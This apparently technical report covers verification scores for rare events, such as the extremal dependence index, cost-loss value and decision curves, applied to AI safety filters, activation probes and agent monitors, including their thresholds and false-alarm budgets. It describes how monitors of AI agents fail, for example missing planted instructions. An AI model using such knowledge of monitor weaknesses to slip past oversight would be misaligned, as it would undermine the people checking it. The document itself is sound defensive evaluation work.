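At Eskdalemuir, the score settled at about 0.65 for the Met Office and 0.35 for persistence before the rainfall level reached 5 mm. These scores correspond to δ values of 0.21 and 0.48, which mean that each time the event became ten times rarer, the hit rate would fall by about 38% for the Met Office and about 67% for persistence. Meteorologists call a score like this non-degenerating because, for very rare events, it settles at a value that depends on the forecaster instead of going to 0 or 1 for every forecaster.

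*Extremal Dependence Indices* (Ferro and Stephenson, 2011) describes serious faults in the score and proposes replacements. The formula leaves out false alarms, so anyone who forecasts the event every time gets a perfect 1. Ferro and Stephenson show that forecasters maximise their expected EDS by warning whenever the chance of the event is above zero. Forecasters can therefore hedge very easily, gaining by forecasting something other than their real judgement.

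The extreme dependency score (EDS) also changes with the base rate, even when the forecaster's hit rate and false positive rate stay the same. In the paper's example, a forecaster has a hit rate of 55% and a false positive rate of 5% in two periods. The event occurs 10% of the time in the first period and 30% in the second, and the EDS drops from 0.59 to 0.34. An earlier fix, the symmetric extreme dependency score, accounts for the number of warnings and is harder to hedge, but it still drops from 0.59 to 0.56.

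### EDI and SEDI

Ferro and Stephenson's repair starts from the fact that when warnings are as common as events, F is close to p for very rare events. They therefore put F in place of p, and called the result the extremal dependence index:

EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

The symmetric version, SEDI, also uses the shares of misses and correct negatives:

SEDI = [ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)] / [ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)]

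It is symmetric, meaning that swapping the labels "event" and "no event" does not change it. As events become rarer, both indices approach the same limit as the EDS. The invented forecaster's EDI is 0.68 in the first row of the table and 0.60 in the last.

For the filter in the running example, ln F is −5.298 and ln H is −0.105, so EDI is 5.193/5.404, or 0.96.

| | Hit rate | False positive rate | Peirce | EDI | SEDI |
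|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's tornadoes | 54.9% | 2.6% | 0.523 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Running example | 90% | 0.5% | 0.895 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Both indices are base-rate independent, meaning that their formulas use only H and F. In the two-period example, EDI is 0.67 and SEDI is 0.71 in both periods. Ferro and Stephenson warn that a base-rate independent index can still change along with the base rate. A forecaster may do worse in winter than in summer because different weather processes are at work, and then H, F and EDI can all change. The advantage of EDI over EDS is that it changes only when performance changes.

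The indices are also asymptotically equitable. Random forecasts score zero on average, but only if the sample is very large.

Ferro and Stephenson say the evaluator should first recalibrate the forecasts by moving the threshold until there are as many warnings as events, then calculate the index and report the original frequency bias beside it. Neither row of the table above meets this condition, because Finley and the filter both issued more warnings than there were events. Recalibrating the filter would mean raising its threshold until it flagged only 100 of the million messages. If 40 of those were hits, its EDI would fall from 0.96 to 0.83. The actual number of hits depends on how the filter ranks the messages, so one operating point isn't enough to calculate it.

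### Solar flares and wind

*Verification of operational solar flare forecast: Case of Regional Warning Center Japan* (Kubo, Den and Ishii, 2017) applies SEDI to events at two levels of rarity. Every day from 2000 to 2015, forecasters in Japan predicted the class of the strongest solar flare in the next 24 hours. Flares of class M or above occurred on 18% of the 5,844 days, and flares of class X, the strongest class, on 2.2%.

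| | Class M or above | Class X |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 649 | 29 |
| Misses | 421 | 101 |
| False alarms | 487 | 56 |
| Correct negatives | 4,287 | 5,658 |
| Frequency bias | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 97.3% |
| Peirce | 0.505 | 0.213 |
| Equitable threat score | 0.327 | 0.147 |
| SEDI | 0.682 | 0.527 |

The Peirce score and the equitable threat score both fall by more than half, while SEDI falls by 23%. Much of the fall in the first two is therefore expected for a rarer event. But the 95% intervals for SEDI don't overlap (0.652 to 0.711 and 0.439 to 0.611), so the forecasters probably did do worse on the strongest flares. The comparison is complicated because they predicted only 65% as many X-class flares as occurred, and the forecasts weren't recalibrated.

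A SEDI of 0.527 is far better than random guessing, but it doesn't show that the forecasters added much. Kubo and colleagues also scored the simple forecast that each day will be like the day before. On almost every measure, they couldn't establish that the human forecasters beat it for X-class flares. They recommend reporting SEDI alongside six other measures, including frequency bias and the hit rate. They also summarise the World Meteorological Organization's 2014 guidance on tropical cyclones, which makes the four counts mandatory and puts EDI in the lowest of three tiers.

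More recent work suggests that EDI is also usable for common events, which is mildly encouraging for anyone comparing a common harm with a rare one. Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026) presented *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)* at the European Meteorological Society's annual meeting. They scored wind forecasts from two similar versions of a weather model, as well as some theoretical tables of counts, and unexpectedly found that EDI gave a consistent assessment for both rare and frequent events. They give no figures in their abstract and note that EDI keeps some of the known limitations of scores based on the four counts.

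### What a high EDI leaves out

EDI does not measure how many alerts a team will have to read. Suppose the team in the running example lowers its threshold, so that the filter catches 99 harmful messages instead of 90 and its false positive rate rises from 0.5% to 5%. False alarms go from about 5,000 to about 50,000, and precision falls from 1.8% to 0.2%. EDI still improves from 0.96 to 0.99, and SEDI from 0.97 to 0.98.

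A classifier with no misses has an EDI of exactly 1 however many false alarms it raises, unless it flags everything, in which case EDI is undefined. A classifier can easily have no misses on a small test set. For example, a filter that catches all 20 harmful examples gets a perfect EDI even if it also flags half of the harmless ones. SEDI is undefined whenever any of the four counts is zero.

Recalibrating a filter first, so that it flags 100 messages when 100 are harmful, prevents it from overwhelming reviewers. But the index then measures performance at a threshold the team may never use. For example, a first-stage filter that deliberately overflags, for a slower model to check, would be scored at a stricter threshold than the one in use.

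Small samples cause a different problem because random forecasts may produce no hits. In 1,000 forecasts with a base rate of 2%, 20 random warnings produce 0.4 hits on average. About two times in three they produce none, and scores of this family then fall to −1. Hogan and colleagues found that random forecasts in this situation average around −0.5 on the symmetric extreme dependency score and on a rescaled odds ratio. The average came within 0.01 of zero only when the sample exceeded 25,000, which is enough to produce about 10 hits by chance. At a base rate of 0.01%, it would take a billion messages to get 10 hits by chance. EDI was introduced after their paper, but it also goes to −1 when there are no hits, so a value near zero or below on a small sample is hard to interpret. This matters less for a filter that is clearly better than chance. Its evaluators can estimate H from an enriched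 test set because the score doesn't depend on the base rate.

A new score also doesn't make up for comparing classifiers at mismatched thresholds. In *A Free Knob*, Munim, Saiem and colleagues (2026) audited AI rain forecasts that researchers compare by threat score at a fixed radar threshold, which only 0.081% of pixels exceed. Two models had the same architecture but were trained separately. The first predicted 28% as many events as occurred and the second 17%, and the second's threat score was 29.5% lower. Munim and colleagues then used held-out data to rescale each model's output to the observed range of values. Rescaling can't improve a model's predictions of where the rain will be heaviest, but it put the second model's threat score 5.3% above the first's.

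When they retrained another model at six levels of rarity, from events covering 20% of the data to events covering 0.26%, the effect grew as events became rarer. Recalibration lowered the threat score by 2.3% at the most common level and raised it by 251% at the rarest, although the rarest scores were so low that the absolute change was small. Rarity made no difference in an image-labelling task where frequency bias was already close to 1. They conclude that evaluators should report frequency bias and, when two systems' biases differ, recalibrate both in the same way.

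Munim and colleagues think reporting SEDI beside the threat score would help but wouldn't remove this sensitivity. They base this on Hogan and colleagues' results for older scores and didn't rerun the comparisons with SEDI. They did check the Peirce score in one comparison of heavy-rain forecasts, where an AI model's lead over a conventional model grew from 0.02 to 0.12 after recalibration. The equivalent precaution for safety filters is to compare them at thresholds where they flag the same share of traffic.

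### Two ways for harm to be rare

Whether any of this applies to a safety filter depends on why the harm is rare. Harmful messages may be rare only because there is so much harmless traffic around them. If that traffic grows without changing in kind, H and F stay the same. For the filter in the running example, the scores would be:

| Base rate | Flags per harmful message | Equitable threat score | EDS | Peirce | EDI |
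|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.895 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.895 | 0.96 |
| 0.1% | 5.9 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.895 | 0.96 |
| 0.01% | 51 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0.895 | 0.96 |

When harmful messages become rarer and the filter stays the same, the equitable threat score falls sharply and the extreme dependency score (EDS) rises slowly. The Peirce score doesn't degenerate in this case, so the extremal dependence index (EDI) isn't needed, and meteorologists' complaint that the Peirce score degenerates for rare events doesn't count against Ebert and Milne's preference for it. The number of flags per harmful message does increase.

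Harm can also be rare because it is more severe, or unlike what the filter saw in training. This is closer to the case of heavy rain, because the definition of the event has changed and the hit rate may fall with it. Suppose a filter rates messages by severity, and a team sets the threshold for each level so that there are as many flags as cases:

| | All dangerous requests | Severe requests only |
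|---|---|---|
| Cases in a million messages | 1,000 | 100 |
| Flags | 1,000 | 100 |
| Hits | 600 | 40 |
| Peirce | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Equitable threat score | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| EDI | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| SEDI | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The Peirce score falls by a third and EDI by about 6%. For EDI to stay at 0.88, the filter would have needed about 52 hits on the severe requests. Its 40 hits are therefore somewhat worse than expected from the usual decline for a rarer event, but the shortfall is much smaller than one would infer from the Peirce score. This comparison helps a researcher who wants to know whether the filter is particularly weak on severe requests. It's less useful to the team running the filter, because the filter still misses 60 of the 100 severe requests.

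There is also less reason to expect a usual decline. The power law behind these scores comes from the statistics of extreme values, and it suits quantities like rainfall, where a very heavy storm is a larger version of an ordinary one. But a new way of disguising a request for weapons instructions differs in kind from the old ones. The filter may catch nearly all such requests or none of them, and its record on common harms may be little help in predicting which.

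Real changes in traffic can combine both kinds of rarity. When Zhang and Ren moved their self-harm detector from Reddit posts to real logs, its EDI fell from 0.98 to 0.69 and its Peirce score from 0.94 to 0.36, going by their published rates. Dilution alone would have changed neither score. A team can check its own filter for such a drop by keeping the threshold fixed and measuring the hit rate separately at each severity level, and separately for attacks that were and weren't in the training data.

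## Setting the threshold from false alarms and costs

The best threshold depends on the classifier's scores, how many false alarms a team can handle, and how much worse the team considers a miss than a false alarm. The team can set a limit on false alarms and catch as much harm as possible within it, or it can weight each type of error by how bad it is and look for the threshold with the lowest weighted total.

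### A budget for false alarms

Suppose reviewers can read 500 messages out of every million. The filter in the running example flags about 5,090, so the team has to raise the threshold. Only 100 of the million messages are harmful, so at least 400 of the 500 flags will be false alarms, and precision can't exceed 20%. The false positive rate must therefore fall from 0.5% to about a tenth of that, between 0.04% and 0.05%, whatever the hit rate is.

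The number to report is the hit rate at that threshold, which depends on how the filter ranks the messages. If the 500 highest-scoring messages include 60 of the harmful ones, the hit rate is 60%, the false positive rate is 0.044% and precision is 12%.

Keeping the old threshold wouldn't save the other 30 hits, because reviewers who picked 500 of the 5,090 flags at random would find about nine harmful messages. Nobody would look at the other 90% of the flags. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls this share the uninvestigated rate and treats a high rate as a sign of alert fatigue. It cites one large security operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

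Researchers who set a false-alarm budget often choose a much looser one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors for AI agents by their hit rate at a false positive rate below 10%. That limit is reasonable for comparing monitors, but in the running example it would allow about 100,000 false alarms, 200 times what the reviewers can read. A monitor that does well at 10% may also have no usable threshold at 0.05%. For example, if a monitor rates suspicion from 1 to 10 and gives 2% of harmless messages the top score, it can stay within the budget only by flagging nothing.

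*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that AUROC is a weak indicator of performance under a limit on false positives. The study tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations, some combined with a text classifier. Gao set each threshold on separate data to keep the false positive rate under 5% with 95% confidence.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Hit rate at the 5% limit | Actual false positive rate |
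|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% |
| Whether an agent will carry out planted instructions | 0.922 | 0% | 0% |

The last column partly explains the monitors' poor results. For the high-stakes requests, Gao had only 69 harmless cases for setting the threshold, so the 95% guarantee required setting it at the highest score among those cases. The monitor then flagged far fewer harmless requests than the limit allowed, and with more calibration data it would probably have caught more than 64% of the high-stakes requests. The last monitor caught none of 38 positive cases.

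### Why a threshold can overshoot its limit

Statisticians call the budget approach Neyman-Pearson classification. It minimises the miss rate while keeping the false positive rate under a limit. The obvious method is to lower the threshold until the false positive rate on a test sample reaches the limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, warn that classifiers built this way are likely to have actual false positive rates well above the limit.

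When a team picks the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within a limit on test data, that threshold may have passed by luck. With 10,000 harmless test messages, a limit of 0.05% allows five false alarms. If the team lowers the threshold as far as it can without causing a sixth, the actual false positive rate will be above the limit about 62% of the time, and more than double the limit about 7% of the time. To be 95% confident of staying within the limit, the team could allow only one false alarm in the 10,000 messages.

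Even that precaution works only if live traffic resembles the test data. In the agent test, Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm limit with the 95% guarantee, but two monitors wrongly flagged 18.7% and 20.0% of the harmless cases in the final test. Chance alone would produce an overshoot as large as the smaller one less than 0.2% of the time, so the cases used to set the thresholds almost certainly differed from those in the final test. A change to the underlying model can have the same effect, as Shire and Kim found with their probes.

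The rate in production can also be lower than the rate set during calibration. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated three classifier systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In production, the systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of traffic.

A false positive limit can also be set for the wrong unit. If an agent's task gives a monitor ten independent chances to raise an alarm, a 5% false positive rate per chance becomes 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, per task. At the 0.5% false positive rate per message of the filter in the running example, about 9.5% of harmless 20-message conversations would contain at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Errors within a conversation are probably correlated, which would lower that figure. A team that reviews or blocks whole conversations should set and measure its limit per conversation.

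An overall limit on false alarms also does not control whom they affect. One of Gao's monitors wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack.

### The cost-loss rule

Setting the threshold from a budget assumes that the number of reviewers is fixed. To decide how many reviewers to hire, or when a filter should block messages by itself, a team has to compare how bad each kind of error is. Meteorologists have used a simple model for this since the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes the model for someone deciding whether to protect against bad weather, such as a council that can grit its roads before a frost.

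Protecting costs C, whether or not the bad weather comes. If it comes and the person hasn't protected, they lose L. Suppose the chance of bad weather is q. Protecting costs C for certain, while doing nothing costs qL on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper when C < qL, or

q > C/L

For a safety filter, C is the cost of acting on a flag, and L is the cost of missing a harmful message. If the flag is a false alarm, C is wasted. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the team should flag every message with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

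The rule works only with accurate probabilities, corrected to the real base rate. In the running example, the 0.001 threshold would correspond to about 0.91 on the raw scores of a classifier trained on balanced data.

Real cost-loss ratios tend to be low. Richardson collects published estimates of 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, and 0.03 for drying raisins. When protection only partly works, the threshold in the model is C divided by the part of the loss that acting can prevent. If reviewers read a flag after the AI system has answered and can prevent only half the harm, the probability needed to justify the review doubles.

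### Relative value

The same model can measure whether a filter is worth having. Let α stand for C/L, and measure all costs as fractions of L. Without a filter, a team can act on every message, at a cost of α per message, or on none, at an average cost of p, the base rate. It would choose whichever is cheaper. A perfect filter would act only on the harmful messages, at a cost of pα. A real filter pays α for each flag and 1 for each miss, which averages

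α[Hp + F(1 − p)] + (1 − H)p

Relative value, V, is the saving from the real filter divided by the saving from a perfect one:

V = [min(α, p) − F(1 − p)α + Hp(1 − α) − p] / [min(α, p) − pα]

A perfect filter has a value of 1, and a filter no better than the cheaper default has a value of 0. When α equals p, the two defaults cost the same. The numerator becomes p(1 − p)(H − F) and the denominator p(1 − p), so V = H − F. This is the Peirce skill score, the highest value the filter can have for anyone. Richardson's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS* explains that the default is hardest to improve on when one course of action is clearly cheaper, and is no help when both cost the same.

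For rare harms, α is usually above the base rate, so the default is to flag nothing. The formula then simplifies to

V = H − (false alarms per harmful message) × α/(1 − α)

The running filter raises 50 false alarms per harmful message. Its value is 0.895 if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, but falls to zero when α/(1 − α) reaches 0.9/50. This fraction is the filter's ratio of hits to false alarms, so α equals precision at that point. The filter is worse than no filter if a false alarm is more than about 1.8% as bad as a miss.

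At the other extreme, flagging everything is better than using the filter when α is below the share of unflagged messages that are harmful, here about 1 in 99,500. The filter is worth using if a miss is between about 57 and 99,500 times as bad as a false alarm. The width of this range on the C/L scale is the Clayton skill score, which is the share of flagged messages that are harmful minus the share of unflagged messages that are harmful.

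The table compares the value of the filter from the running example at four thresholds. The hits at the stricter and looser thresholds are invented, but the figures show why no single threshold suits everyone.

| How many times as bad a miss is | 100 flags, 40 hits | 500 flags, 60 hits | 5,090 flags, 90 hits | 50,100 flags, 99 hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **0.33** | 0.11 | −4.7 | −54.6 |
| 100 | 0.39 | **0.56** | 0.40 | −4.1 |
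| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.60 | **0.85** | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | **0.94** |

Each threshold is the best choice in one row. Setting a review budget therefore implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Among these four settings, 500 flags is the best choice only if a miss is between about 20 and 153 times as bad as a false alarm. A team that considers a miss 1,000 times as bad, but can review only 500 messages, has too few reviewers by its own standards.

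### Decision curves and harms that nobody can price

Medical researchers use almost the same method to judge tests that lead to treatment. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* credits it to a 2006 paper by Vickers and Elkin. The doctor or patient chooses a threshold probability t, the lowest risk of disease that would justify treatment, and the method calculates

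net benefit = hits/n − (false alarms/n) × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of patients. The threshold expresses how someone weighs the two errors. In the example in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower, considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. This ratio is four and not five because it compares an unnecessary biopsy with the net benefit of finding a cancer, after subtracting the cost of the biopsy.

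At a threshold of 1%, the running filter's net benefit is 90 − 5,000/99, or about 40 per million messages. It is as useful as a filter that catches 40 harmful messages and raises no false alarms. Dividing by the 100 harmful messages gives 0.40, the same as the filter's relative value in the table. Net benefit divided by the number of harmful messages equals relative value whenever the threshold is above the base rate.

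Hoessly (2026) gives the medical versions of the two limits in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*. A test is better than treating nobody only if its precision exceeds t, and better than treating everybody only if the rate of disease among people who test negative is below t. A team can check both conditions without calculating net benefit.

An obvious objection is that nobody knows how much harm a catastrophe would do, so nobody can calculate C/L for a filter that screens for help with weapons. Medicine has a similar problem. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning during breast* traces net benefit to a formula by Peirce that counts a profit for each hit and a loss for each false alarm, and says that in most applications nobody can measure the profit or the loss.

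The usual answer is to plot value or net benefit over a range of ratios and see whether the decision changes. If one person thinks a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is 50,000 times as bad, both should prefer the running filter to no filter and to flagging everything. They would disagree about the threshold, but the plot would show how much each would lose by accepting the other's choice. Richardson adds that people can avoid putting their losses in money by saying how likely the bad outcome would have to be before they would act. People who fear a large loss may choose a lower probability than average costs alone would suggest.

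Plotting a range helps less if someone considers the harm almost unlimited. As L grows, C/L approaches zero and the rule eventually flags everything, which for a filter that blocks messages means closing the service. A company that won't do that has put some limit on the loss from a miss, and stating this limit as a false-alarm budget may be more practical than arguing about how bad a disaster would be. Hoessly also cautions that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold isn't tied to the real harms and benefits of the action.

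The result can also depend heavily on the test set. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested a guard that decides which of a coding agent's actions a person should approve. Turan weighted the worst kind of miss 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, and the best policy under that weighting was to send almost everything to the person. Turan acknowledges that the chosen ratio produces this result, but the test set also contributed, because 83 of its 125 actions were dangerous. At the running example's base rate, the same 50-to-1 ratio would make the filter slightly worse than no filter.

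### How Anthropic and Google set their thresholds

Anthropic's first published system of this kind used false-alarm limits. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built classifiers to stop people from getting around a model's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their prototype put robustness first and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, which made it impractical.

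For a later version of the classifiers, aimed at chemical weapons, the researchers tried combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while meeting three limits on false positives. On WildChat, the false positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points for conversations with several turns and could be at most 5% for single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, the rate could rise by at most 5 percentage points. The resulting system blocked about 95% of attack attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

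On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The false positive rate rose more for chemistry questions, so an ordinary chemistry student was more likely than other users to trigger a false alarm.

The successor that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 had a refusal rate of 0.05% over a month in which it judged production traffic without acting on it. They compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but a fairer comparison is with the previous-generation system in their own tests, which refused 0.073%. By that measure false alarms fell only modestly, but testers found serious weaknesses about a quarter as often per attempt, and the new system needed much less computing power.

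Google DeepMind weighted the errors instead. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They scored each probe by a weighted average of its error rates, with these weights:

- 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic
- 5 for misses
- 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks

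They wanted the probes to almost never flag ordinary prompts, but could accept occasional flags on security questions. They chose the threshold using only ordinary prompts and attacks, so the weight of 2 affected the comparison of finished probes but not the threshold.

These weights count the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. Because they apply to rates and not to individual messages, each miss counts for more when harm is rarer, as with the Peirce score. At the running example's base rate, the weights would treat each miss as about 1,000 times as bad as each false alarm. If harmful messages were 1% of traffic, the ratio would be only about 10.

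Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of 1 in an earlier weighting and 5 in the final one. With the earlier weights, the probe design they selected for most of their experiments wrongly flagged 0.21% of harmless coding prompts and missed 16.7% of short attacks. With the final weights, the same design wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed 8.6%. At the running example's base rate, the change would catch about eight more harmful messages per million but cause about 4,900 more false alarms, or roughly 600 for each extra hit. It is worthwhile only for someone who considers a miss more than about 600 times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers also tried strict limits on the false positive rate but found them confusing, because a small change in a probe could push it over the limit and change its score abruptly.

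### Blocking and human review

Wrongly blocking a message deprives a user of an answer, while reviewing a harmless one takes a minute of a reviewer's time, so the two actions have different values of C and need different thresholds. Suppose a review costs 1 unit, a wrongful block costs 20 and a miss costs 1,000, and that reviewers are always right and can act in time. Reviewing is better than doing nothing when the chance of harm is above 1/1,000, or 0.1%. Blocking without a review is better than reviewing when the expected cost of a wrongful block is less than 1, which requires a chance of harm above 95%. The team should therefore pass messages below 0.1%, block those above 95% and review the rest. Without reviewers, it should block everything above about 2%.

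*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) studies this kind of design with a fixed number of reviews and finds that people should review the cases with probabilities closest to 0.5. That makes sense when the two errors are equally bad. With the costs in this example, a review saves the most when the chance of harm is about 2%, because without a review, blocking and passing would have about the same expected cost there.

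A second classifier can replace the reviewer. Cunningham and colleagues tested a system on live traffic in which a probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, roughly 110 times the share that the system refused. If the company had used the probe's threshold for refusals, the system would have refused about 55,000 exchanges in a million. In an earlier two-stage version, the team set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of known attacks and the second to limit false alarms.

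The threshold can affect how often human reviewers make mistakes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports that people checking a face-recognition system's matches caught its false positives less than half as often at the strictest threshold as at lower ones. The false matches that remain at a strict threshold are probably the most convincing. If the same is true of messages flagged as harmful, a stricter threshold will give reviewers fewer false alarms, but they will recognise a smaller share of those as false alarms.

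Too many reviews may also cause misses. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 cases and then gets worse with each one. When the guard sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan built this fatigue into the simulation, so it can't show how many reviews a real person can handle. A team could measure that by mixing known harmful messages into the review queue and tracking what share reviewers catch as the queue gets longer.

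## Measuring prevalence and misses in live traffic

A team that weighs misses against false alarms needs to know its filter's hit rate, but it can't calculate this from its review queue because reviewers normally see only the messages that the filter flags. Those are enough to measure precision but not misses. In the running example, the filter catches 90 of the 100 harmful messages, but a team that counts only the harmful messages it knows about would calculate a hit rate of 90 out of 90, or 100%. The team would also get 100% if the filter had caught only 9 of the 100.

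Medical researchers call this verification bias. In a study of a screening test, doctors may give the definitive test mainly to patients who screened positive. They then find few of the cases that the screening missed, so the screening test looks more sensitive than it is.

Some misses are found in other ways, such as through complaints. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is some evidence of a high hit rate, but only for misbehaviour that employees noticed. Reports can also be a poor measure of how much harm occurs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found that the prevalence of violating content on Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

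The remedy is to label a random sample of the unflagged messages too. But when harm is rare, a uniform sample has to be very large. In the running example, only about one unflagged message in 99,500 is harmful, so a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing no misses. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the team would need to label about 300,000.

### Sampling by classifier score

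Pinterest defines prevalence as the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. To get more information from each label, it oversamples posts that are likely to be violations. Every day it draws a sample in which a post's chance of selection is proportional to its views times a risk score from a safety classifier, and a language model labels the sample according to a written policy. A small constant added to every score gives every post some chance of selection.

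Such a sample contains far too many violating posts to be representative, so the estimate divides each post's contribution by its chance of selection:

prevalence = Σ (views × label / chance) / Σ (views / chance)

The label is 1 for a violating post and 0 for any other. A post that was ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much, which removes the bias from unequal selection.

Dobi and colleagues compared this with sampling by views alone, which amounts to a uniform sample of views. With the same number of labels, the score-weighted samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violating posts in three policy areas. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, weighting by score narrowed the 95% interval by 46%, an improvement that would otherwise take more than three times as many labels. When they made the risk scores less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63% but the estimate stayed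 unbiased.

The same method can estimate a filter's misses. Suppose the team in the running example splits its unflagged messages into two groups by score and labels 5,000 from each. The miss counts for both groups are invented.

| Unflagged messages | Number | True misses | Chance of selection | Misses found | Each counts as | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 8 | 1 in 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
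| All lower scores | 984,910 | 2 | 1 in 197 | 0 | 197 | 0 |

The team estimates 8 misses and a hit rate of 90/98, or 92%, close to the true rate of 90%. If it forgot the weights and reported 4 misses in 10,000 messages, it would estimate about 400 misses and a hit rate of 18%.

The estimate is unbiased, which means it is correct on average over many repetitions. About 1% of the time, the sample from the lower group would include one of the two misses there. That miss would count as 197 misses, and the estimated hit rate would fall to about 30%. The rest of the time, those two misses would have no effect on the estimate. Weighting by score therefore works well for harmful messages that the filter nearly caught, but badly for those it scored as clearly harmless, such as a new kind of attack. Using a different classifier's scores to draw the sample may help if the two classifiers make different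 mistakes.

Dobi and colleagues had a similar problem when they weighted too aggressively by raising the risk scores to the fourth power. Violating posts made up 20% of the simulated sample, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with ordinary scores, because a few posts with tiny chances of selection dominated each estimate. They recommend the mildest weighting that yields enough violations.

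Labelling errors cause even more trouble. If a labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless messages as harmful, it will mark about 5 of the 5,000 low-scoring ones. Each has a weight of 197, so together they would add nearly 1,000 nonexistent misses to the estimate. A person should recheck the positive labels, starting with those with the largest weights. Pinterest sends these to experts when its estimate changes suddenly.

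The harms Pinterest measured are also less rare than the one in the running example. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, its system can detect weekly changes in prevalence of 5% to 6.5%. Detecting changes that small takes several hundred violating posts in each day's sample, so all three kinds of violation must account for well over one view in 10,000.

### Working backwards from the flag rate

A team that knows its filter's error rates might hope to skip labelling traffic and calculate the prevalence from the flag rate. The flag rate, y, equals F + (H − F)p, the relationship that Collot and colleagues use for AI judges. Solving for the base rate gives

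p = (y − F)/(H − F)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the running example, y is 0.50895%, so the corrected prevalence is 0.00895%/0.895 = 0.01%.

But if the team estimates F at 0.51% instead of 0.50%, the estimated prevalence is −0.001%, or minus 12 harmful messages in a million. If it estimates F at 0.49%, the estimated prevalence is 0.021%, about twice the true figure. An error in the hit rate matters much less. Using 80% instead of 90% only raises the estimate to 0.011%.

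To estimate the base rate to within 50% of its true value with 95% confidence, the team would need to measure F on about 9.5 million labelled harmless messages. It could get the same accuracy by labelling about 150,000 random messages from traffic and counting the harmful ones.

A team that has already reviewed its flags has a better option, because it can count the hits directly and divide by the hit rate:

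p = precision × y/H

With 90 hits in a million messages and a hit rate of 90%, this formula again gives 0.01%, and it no longer includes F.

### Intervals for a corrected rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to AI judges. They give an interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the judged data. In this report's notation, the variance is

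[y(1 − y)/n + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/m₀ + p²H(1 − H)/m₁] / (H − F)²

where n is the number of cases that the judge alone has labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful cases that people have labelled too. Before calculating the interval, Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect judgement to each of the human-labelled groups. Without this step, a judge that made no mistakes on a small sample would appear to have no uncertainty.

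The method works well when what it measures is common. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges tested gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used alone, although one did on an easier benchmark.

For a rare harm, p² is so small that the uncertainty in H hardly matters, and a large n makes the first term negligible. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from F, so nearly all the human labels should go to harmless cases. In the running example, Lee and colleagues' shortcut for dividing the labels gives 44 harmless cases for each harmful one, but minimising their variance formula directly gives about 2,350. The shortcut assumes that the flag rate is close to the true rate, but here the flag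 rate is about 50 times as high.

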